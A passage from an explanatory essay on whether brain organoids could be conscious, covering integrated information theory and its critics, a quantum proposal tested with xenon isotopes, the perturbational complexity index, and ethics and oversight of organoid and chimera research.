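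The case is harder if each artificial neuron has a small digital chip inside. Marshall and colleagues explain that under IIT a group of small parts counts as a single larger unit only if the group is itself integrated. A defender of IIT therefore has to accept that whether the person remained conscious could depend on the layout of the chips, even though nobody, apparently including the person, would notice a difference. Shanahan does not conclude that IIT is false, and thinks we should wait until human-level AI exists before deciding whether it is conscious.

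### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues used this kind of case to raise an objection about evidence. They started from the fact that a network with loops can be "unfolded" into a one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In a loop, a unit's output feeds back to affect it at a later step. The unfolded network instead has a fresh copy of the units for each step, and each copy passes its state to the next. It needs far more units and matches the original only for a limited number of steps, but within that limit nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. Yet the unfolded network has a Φ of zero even when the original has a high Φ.

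Tononi and Koch accepted in 2014 that a network whose signals run only one way could in principle behave just like a person and still experience nothing. Albantakis and colleagues give an example of two three-unit networks that do the same job. One forms a complex with a Φ of 21.01. The other, in which signals run only from one unit to the other two, splits into two tiny complexes.

Critics object that no experiment on behaviour could support the distinction. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) explains that researchers test a theory of consciousness by looking for mismatches between the experience it predicts and the experience a subject reports. A network and its unfolded twin would give identical reports, but IIT predicts experience only in the original network. If we believe both sets of reports, IIT is wrong about the twin, but if we reject the twin's reports because its Φ is zero,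 we are assuming the theory we are testing. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that IIT's predictions are not directly testable.

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that theories based on function also fail formal requirements of falsifiability and non-triviality. If so, the unfolding argument is not a reason to prefer functionalism to IIT, though the failure of functionalist theories would not support IIT either.

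A better reply comes from the order in which Tononi and Koch want to test the theory. They would start with healthy people, for instance by testing whether Φ collapses under anaesthesia and returns in dreams, then move on to monkeys before extrapolating to machines. No human brain is an unfolded network, so people's reports can be evidence for or against IIT as a theory of human brains.

This reply works for brains but not for computers. A rival theory could agree with IIT about every human brain and still count a computer as conscious, and no experiment on people would decide between the two. Koch acknowledged in Scientific American that the two dominant theories of consciousness reach opposite conclusions about machines. IIT reaches its conclusion because it holds that the unity of experience requires physical feedback. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical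 Zombies* (2019) objects that this is only an assumption.

These objections are a bigger problem for Koch's view of computers than for his view of organoids. A functionalist can accept that an organoid might be conscious if its neurons perform the right computations. Koch can therefore take organoids seriously without refuting functionalism, but he must refute it to rule out a conscious program.

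### The quantum proposal

Koch also co-authored a proposal that ties consciousness to quantum physics. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) suggest that an experience arises whenever a quantum superposition forms. A superposition is a combination of several possible states, such as the 0 and 1 of a qubit. Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and the co-authors include Kosik, the organoid sceptic.

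The physicist Roger Penrose proposed in 1989 that a conscious moment occurs when a superposition collapses into one definite state. Neven and colleagues reverse this, proposing that it occurs when a superposition forms, because Penrose's version has a problem with entangled qubits. Measuring one qubit collapses the superposition for all of them, however far apart they are. If they all had an experience at that moment, someone could use the effect to send a message faster than light, which physics rules out.

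In the new version, three qubits that go straight from 000 to 111 experience nothing. If they go from 000 into a superposition of 100, 010 and 001, they experience one of those three states. Neven and colleagues rely on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, so each experience is definite within its branch. Entangled qubits share an experience, while qubits in separate superpositions have separate ones.

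Under IIT, ordinary neurons with the right wiring would be enough for consciousness, whether or not any superposition lasted long enough to matter. Under the quantum proposal, an organoid with perfect wiring would also need tissue that could sustain entanglement to have a rich, unified experience. The two ideas overlap, since Neven and colleagues suggest using quantum versions of Φ to measure what an experience contains. But Koch's 2026 remark about quantum computers belongs with IIT, because he appealed to the irreducibility of entangled qubits and not to the moment when a superposition forms.

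Koch is sceptical of the quantum proposal, according to the Allen Institute's *quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* (May 2024), which quotes his recent book: "the brain is wet and warm, hardly conducive to subtle quantum interactions." He remains open to it because evolution can exploit anything the laws of physics allow. He and Neven sound more committed in Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness*, where they write that an adequate description of one rich experience needs hundreds of entangled qubits, if not thousands or more. A reviewer, whose comments the journal published with *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, thought that one could consider at most separate local systems with a few degrees of freedom each, which a classical model could describe. If the reviewer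 is right, entanglement can't explain the unity of a human experience.

### Xenon and qubits

The planned tests begin with xenon, an inert gas that works as an anaesthetic. In 2018 Li and colleagues gave each of four groups of mice a different isotope of xenon. The isotopes have different numbers of neutrons but almost the same chemistry. The two with nuclear spin, a quantum property, were about 30% less potent than the two without it. Koch and his collaborators suspect that spin allows larger superpositions, which would partly counteract the anaesthetic.

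By May 2024 they were trying to replicate the result in fruit flies and lab-grown human brain cells, and the Allen Institute expected studies of quantum activity in the brain to produce results within a few years. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, where Koch is chief scientist, funds the experiment. Researchers can see whether a fly stops moving, but they must judge an organoid by its electrical activity alone. Neven told New Scientist (2024) that they planned to record the usual signals and compare how strongly each isotope suppresses them. Another anaesthetic, isoflurane, has already dampened the activity of organoids implanted in mice.

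It would be surprising if isotopes of an anaesthetic affected an organoid differently, but this would not show that the organoid had been conscious, because anaesthetics can quieten neurons whether or not they support an experience. The researchers would also have to rule out the isotopes' small differences in mass as the cause. Even a clear effect of spin would not test whether superposition is connected to experience.

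The next experiment would place an organoid between two qubits that have no direct link. If the qubits became entangled through it, the organoid would have acted as a quantum channel, and a purely classical description of the tissue would be inadequate. Neven and colleagues would also try smaller biological systems, such as a single nerve cell or a protein. A positive result would partly answer the "wet and warm" objection, but a protein that passed the same test would still be a poor candidate for rich experience.

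Only the last proposed experiment would involve someone who could report an experience. It would entangle a quantum computer with a human brain, and the person could then say whether their experience had become richer. Koch thinks the experiment is unlikely to happen in his lifetime.

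## Testing an organoid and deciding how to treat it

Nobody can ask an organoid whether it feels anything, and it has too many cells for anyone to calculate its Φ. The calculation has to cover every state the system could be in, and the number of states doubles with each on-off unit added. A system of 300 such units has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and an organoid has far more than 300 cells.

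Behaviour doesn't help much either. Physicians judge unresponsive patients partly by whether they blink or flinch, and Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* points out that an organoid can do neither. But researchers can attach an organoid to something that moves. At a conference, Muotri showed a spider-like robot that walked or stopped according to an organoid's electrical patterns. Madeline Lancaster's team grew organoids next to a mouse's spinal column and back muscle, and the muscle began to contract once nerves from the organoid had connected. According to *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), three organoids together did significantly better than one at a Braille encoding task, though scientists aren't sure why. None of this is good evidence of feeling. The robot's builders decided which signals would make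 it walk, and a muscle twitches in response to any nerve that fires.

### Zap and zip

Koch's preferred alternative is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which he calls "zap and zip". Tononi and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini developed the method to find out whether patients who don't respond are nevertheless conscious. It has four steps:

1. A coil held to the scalp sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex, many times over.
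2. An EEG records the response, and the researchers average it over the repetitions.
3. They turn the average into a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each cortical location and a column for each moment. A one means that the location was responding to the pulse at that moment.
4. A compression algorithm like the one behind "zip" files looks for repeated patterns in the grid. The harder the grid is to compress, the higher the score.

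The score is

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

where c is the number of distinct patterns that the algorithm finds and L is the number of entries in the grid. H is the grid's entropy, which is 1 when ones and zeros are equally common and lower when one of them dominates. Dividing by H stops a grid from scoring low merely because it contains few ones. A grid with no pattern at all scores about 1.

The reasoning behind the test comes from IIT. If the response dies out near where the pulse landed, the cortex is not acting as a whole. If every region responds the same way, the regions are not doing different things. Both kinds of response compress well. Only a cortex whose parts differ and affect one another gives a widespread response that is hard to compress.

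In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues calibrated the index on 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries. A cut-off of 0.31 separated everyone who was conscious from everyone who was not. The conscious group included people who had been dreaming or under the anaesthetic ketamine and could describe their experiences afterwards. The team then tested 81 patients with severe brain damage. Of the 38 whose behaviour showed minimal signs of consciousness, 36 scored above the cut-off, as did 9 of the 43 who showed none. Those nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the test may have been wrong, and we can't tell which from their behaviour.

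In 2019 Koch suggested adapting the test to organoids and ranking their awareness on a similar scale, as Upworthy Science reported. One electrode could deliver the pulse, and an array of electrodes could record the response.

Ilaria Colombi, Massimini and colleagues tried something similar in 2021 on flat cultures of cortical neurons. These cultures tend to fire in slow, synchronised bursts, a little like a cortex in deep sleep. The team added carbachol, a drug that imitates one of the brain's arousing chemicals. The neurons' spontaneous activity became much more complex, but their PCI rose only moderately, whereas arousal clearly raises it in slices of cortex and in whole brains. The researchers suspected that the cultures lacked the necessary architecture, such as strong sideways connections and feedback loops. If so, a cortical carpet would need the right wiring as well as the right chemistry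 to wake up. The result is mildly encouraging for the test, because PCI did not simply follow how irregular the firing was. The review *Brain Organoids* mentions that researchers have proposed using PCI on organoids, but it is not yet a validated test for them.

The cut-off of 0.31 would mean little for an organoid. It comes from human brains that researchers stimulated and recorded through the skull, and the score is likely to change with the number of recording sites, the strength of the pulse and whether the instrument picks up single cells or whole regions. To set a new cut-off for electrode arrays, researchers would need some organoids they already knew were conscious and others they knew were not. In human studies, researchers learn this from what people report.

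A high score would not prove that Φ is high, either. A pulse could set off a varied, widespread response in a large network whose signals run only one way, and IIT gives such a network a Φ of zero. This doesn't matter much in patients, because human cortex is full of loops. In an organoid, researchers would have to check separately that the wiring has loops.

### A proposal from the rival camp

Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France published their own framework for testing organoids in the journal Neuron on 11 November 2026. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that Melloni does not think present organoids are conscious, but that she wants scientists to work out the tests now because the technology is developing quickly.

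Dehaene is a leading proponent of global neuronal workspace theory. In this theory, a stimulus becomes conscious about a quarter of a second after it arrives, when activity "ignites" across a network that links the front of the cortex to distant sensory areas. PCI doesn't measure ignition. A cortical carpet with no equivalent of the front of the brain could give a complex response to a pulse. Koch would take that response as a sign of consciousness, but a workspace theorist would see no workspace in the carpet.

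The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Scientific American that this problem is circular, because our confidence that an organoid is conscious depends on which theory we already believe. A result that satisfied both theories would be much more persuasive than a high PCI alone, but it would still not convince someone who thinks consciousness requires a body.

### When to pause, and whom to tell

Although there is no agreed test for consciousness in organoids, Jeziorski, Koch and colleagues drew up a decision tree of milestones that an organoid would probably have to pass on the way to consciousness. They advise caution if an organoid passes either of two milestones: spontaneous oscillations in cortical tissue, or a complex response to zap and zip. The more milestones an organoid passes, the more likely it is to be conscious.

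A researcher whose organoid reaches any milestone should at least alert the institution's animal research committee or the board that reviews research on people. The researcher should also anaesthetise the organoid before discarding it. The paper suggests that if organoids showed a significant PCI, it might be time for scientists and ethicists to pause and think about the future of the research.

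Taken literally, this advice already applied to the organoids that Trujillo and colleagues described in 2019, because those organoids had the oscillations. The advice is not very demanding, since reaching a milestone doesn't oblige anyone to stop. Jeziorski and colleagues also concede that research institutions normally have no mechanism for dealing with questions about brain organoids, so a researcher who followed the tree might alert a committee that had no rules to apply. Disagreement among the authors may be one reason the advice is so modest. Scientific American reported that the paper was months late, partly because several of them could not agree on the basic requirements for consciousness.

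Nenad Sestan's team at Yale had already taken many of the steps in the tree. The team was restoring some cellular activity in the brains of pigs that had been dead for hours, and used chemical blockers to prevent brain-wide activity. When the researchers saw what looked like a coordinated EEG in one brain, they stopped at once. A specialist told them that the pattern was not consistent with consciousness, but they anaesthetised the brains anyway and asked for guidance from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose neuroethics panel agreed that they should keep using anaesthetic. So the procedure is workable, although a pig's brain is a far stronger candidate for consciousness than an organoid.

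The advice to anaesthetise depends on anaesthetics affecting an organoid as they affect a brain. *Anesthetic-induced neurodevelopmental changes with region-specific responses to propofol in forebrain organoids* reports that propofol, a common anaesthetic, made neurons in cortical organoids fire more. The researchers were studying the drug's effects on development, so we can't tell from this result what a dose just before disposal would do. It is still a reason to check that activity falls before throwing the tissue away.

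### Koch's ethical position

Koch said in 2019 that if an organoid turned out to be conscious, researchers should minimise its suffering and avoid it where possible, as they do, or should do, with laboratory animals. He did not say that they should stop experimenting. He mentioned his father's Parkinson's disease, a daughter who had died in infancy, and a close friend with schizophrenia who had killed herself. Eliminating such things "requires experimentation", he said, and scientists have to go into it "with open eyes".

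The 2018 Nature article that Koch signed with Farahany and others took a similar position. It used the term "brain surrogates" for organoids, living tissue taken from human brains, and animals with human brain cells. The signatories wanted an ethical framework while the technology was still young, but did not ask for a halt. They asked how to measure sentience, what tissue donors should consent to, who should be responsible for a surrogate, and what should happen to it after the experiment. Jeziorski and colleagues cite the article for its call for a committee dedicated to overseeing this research.

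Muotri and others have said they would welcome rules that made researchers justify the number of organoids they use, use them only when no other method will do, limit any pain and dispose of them humanely. Animal researchers already work under similar rules, but those rules rely on signs of distress that an organoid can't show. PCI would not replace those signs, because it is meant to show whether there is experience, not whether the experience is unpleasant. A dreaming person can score well above the cut-off whether the dream is pleasant or a nightmare.

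It is also possible that pure cortex can't suffer. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports on two neuroscientists who conclude that raw consciousness arises in the brainstem, because stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. If they are right, researchers should worry less about cortical carpets and more about assembloids that include brainstem tissue, even though Koch and his co-authors regard the brainstem as merely a background condition for consciousness. A less drastic explanation also fits the evidence. Pain may depend on a pattern of activity across several cortical areas, which an electrode at a single point would be unlikely to reproduce.

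### Human tissue in an animal's brain

Koch thinks that chimeras, here meaning animals with human-derived neural tissue in their brains, raise no special problem about consciousness for now. In his 2020 slides for the National Academies, he noted that human cells had improved the behaviour of some host animals, but that there was no evidence of qualitatively different abilities. Mice with a humanised version of FOXP2, a gene connected with speech, did not acquire language. He concluded that ordinary animal welfare standards should apply unless the number of human cells increased dramatically.

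Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals*, object that this kind of approach covers only the host, although the graft might have a moral status of its own. At first the graft lies in the skull without being a working part of the host's brain, but the host's blood vessels grow into it and help it mature. Later it becomes functionally integrated, and Kataoka and colleagues consider it unclear whether it could then still be a separate subject of experience.

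In principle, IIT gives an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the graft by itself has a Φ of 3 and the host's cortex has a Φ of 8. If only a few fibres join them, cutting those fibres makes little difference, so the two together have a Φ near zero. The skull then contains two complexes, each with its own experience. As connections grow in both directions, the Φ of the combined tissue rises. Once it exceeds 8, the combined tissue is the complex. Since complexes can't overlap, the animal then has a single experience to which the graft contributes, and neither part has its own.

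On this view, a second subject is a concern before integration, while the graft is maturing but still poorly connected. Some connection does not remove the concern, because a part can exchange signals with a complex and remain outside it. In practice, "well integrated" is a judgement about anatomy.

A study from Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford, published in September 2026, comes close to the exception that Koch made. The researchers engineered mice to lack nearly all of their cerebral cortex and, soon after birth, transplanted human cortical organoids into the space, according to The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026). *Mäuse mit Großhirn aus menschlichen Stammzellen* (Knoblich, Helmstaedter and Schäfer, 2026) reports that in three months the grafts grew to 4.7 times their original volume and made up about 92% of the animals' cortical tissue.

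The number of human cells has increased greatly, but so far the mice have shown no new kind of behaviour. Mice without a cortex can breathe, sleep, wake, move about and mate, but they lack complex learning and fine coordination. The mice with grafts did better on a walking test and showed traces of working memory in a maze. They partly recovered the abilities of an ordinary mouse, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the human neurons were responsible. The organoid researcher Jürgen Knoblich adds that even at the end of the experiments the human cells corresponded to those of a second-trimester fetus.

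Ordinary welfare standards therefore still seem adequate for these mice, but the usual description of a graft as joining the host's experience no longer fits very well. If Koch is right that experience depends on cortex, and if the graft is mature enough to support experience, most of what such a mouse feels would depend on human cells.

### Consciousness and moral status

Jeziorski and colleagues call consciousness a threshold condition for moral status. They add that a low level of consciousness does not by itself imply a high status, and that an organoid might first deserve to be treated like a mouse. Even this would change how organoids are kept, because, as they put it, nobody would keep a mouse in a jar the size of its body.

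Lavazza goes further in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, arguing that a sentient organoid would deserve special consideration both because it has experiences and because it is of human origin. He thinks it would probably be wrong to make organoids conscious deliberately to study consciousness, since that would use them merely as a means, even if the results helped patients. Muotri, who is willing to make a conscious organoid, told Scientific American that he sees little difference between experimenting on an organoid and on a mouse. Koch is closer to Muotri on this point, because he appeals to suffering rather than human dignity.

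If IIT is true, consciousness alone can't give something a strong moral claim. If any trace of experience were enough for protection, the rules would have to cover photodiodes and kidney organoids. A defender of IIT could say that protection should increase with Φ, but Kreitmair argues in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* that tying moral status and research protections to degrees of consciousness is a mistake. Kataoka and colleagues' distinction between neutral experience and experience that feels good or bad seems more useful. Φ measures only how rich an experience is, but a faint pain would matter more to most people than a rich experience that the organoid did not mind having.

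Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues discuss a precautionary principle that researchers should assume an organoid is conscious if they are unsure whether it is and might harm it if it were. The principle is appealing when there is no accepted test for consciousness. But it needs a limit on which doubts count, or it would also apply to IIT's photodiode.

### Should policy rest on a disputed theory?

In September 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the theory implausibly implies, among other things, that organoids in petri dishes are likely conscious. They also warned that if the public came to see IIT as established, this could affect matters including organoid testing, stem-cell research and abortion.

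The letter was roughly right about what IIT implies, but it didn't mention that an organoid's experience might be faint, or that Koch had played down the consciousness of current organoids. Its warning about policy is a reason to present the theory to the public carefully, but not evidence that the theory is false or unscientific. The signatories' better argument was that nobody had tested the theory's core claims, a complaint that the unfolding argument supports.

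Tononi, Koch and other defenders of IIT replied in Nature Neuroscience in 2025 that the theory is testable and that the dispute is between two paradigms, one that starts from experience and one that starts from what the brain does. This is a fair answer to the charge of "pseudoscience", but it doesn't give anyone outside the dispute a reason to base rules on IIT. Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who co-wrote the letter, have since extended their criticism beyond IIT. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, describes their new paper in Neuron, in which they argue that grand theories of consciousness, including workspace theory, have not proved their worth.

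A doctor who rejects IIT can still use PCI at the bedside, because people's reports have shown that it works. Organoids can't report experiences, so interpreting their PCI depends on IIT. How much weight to give a disputed theory then depends on how much we would sacrifice by acting on it. Notifying a committee and adding an anaesthetic take little effort, so a small chance that IIT is right is enough to justify them. Giving up research that might help patients would be a much greater sacrifice, and justifying it would require better evidence than IIT can offer at present.

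### The moratorium call and oversight after Asilomar

Elan Ohayon, Ann Lam and Paul Tsang drew the opposite conclusion in October 2019. Lavazza reports that they wanted researchers to stop implanting human brain organoids in animals and doing any other organoid work with a reasonable chance of producing sentience. "We don't want people doing research where there is potential for something to suffer," Ohayon and colleagues said.

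Their evidence came from computer models of small networks, which they used to look for minimal conditions for sentience. They conceded that guidelines based on the models would miss other forms of sentience. The models can't show that an organoid feels anything, so the proposal depends on what counts as a "reasonable chance". Koch and Ohayon would set that threshold at very different levels. They also disagree about animals. Ohayon and colleagues would have ended the transplants that Koch was content to leave under ordinary welfare rules.

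The moratorium did not happen. Scientific American surveyed the rules and found no regulation in the United States or Europe that would have stopped a researcher from creating consciousness. The NIH's neuroethics panel did not routinely require an ethical assessment of organoid proposals, because its members thought consciousness was unlikely to arise. The National Academies published a report on oversight in April 2021. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines, last updated in 2025, also cover organoids in chimeras. Knoblich says that several committees, inside and outside Stanford, reviewed the 2026 mouse experiments by exemplary standards, so research can be scrutinized without a special law. But Wood and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss the case for revised safeguards.

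In November 2025 Pașca hosted a meeting of scientists, philosophers and others in Pacific Grove, California, known as the Asilomar conference. He told Zimmer (2025) that attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is "ludicrous", but that the ethics were still important to discuss. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun planned to raise a newer concern, that large arrays of organoids built for computing might spontaneously gain some features of a human brain. The decision tree was written with disease models in mind and does not cover such arrays. A company building computers may also have no ethics board to alert.

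Who should have a say in the research is also unsettled. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* notes that people with profound autism, who often can't speak for themselves, are largely absent from decisions about it, and that their parents and carers do not currently count as stakeholders. Muotri cites the needs of people with profound autism, among other patients, in defence of the work.

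A year after the meeting, Melloni and colleagues were still calling for an international body to regulate organoid research. Weiler describes Asilomar as a first step towards involving everyone concerned. Koch and his co-signatories had asked for a dedicated oversight committee in 2018.
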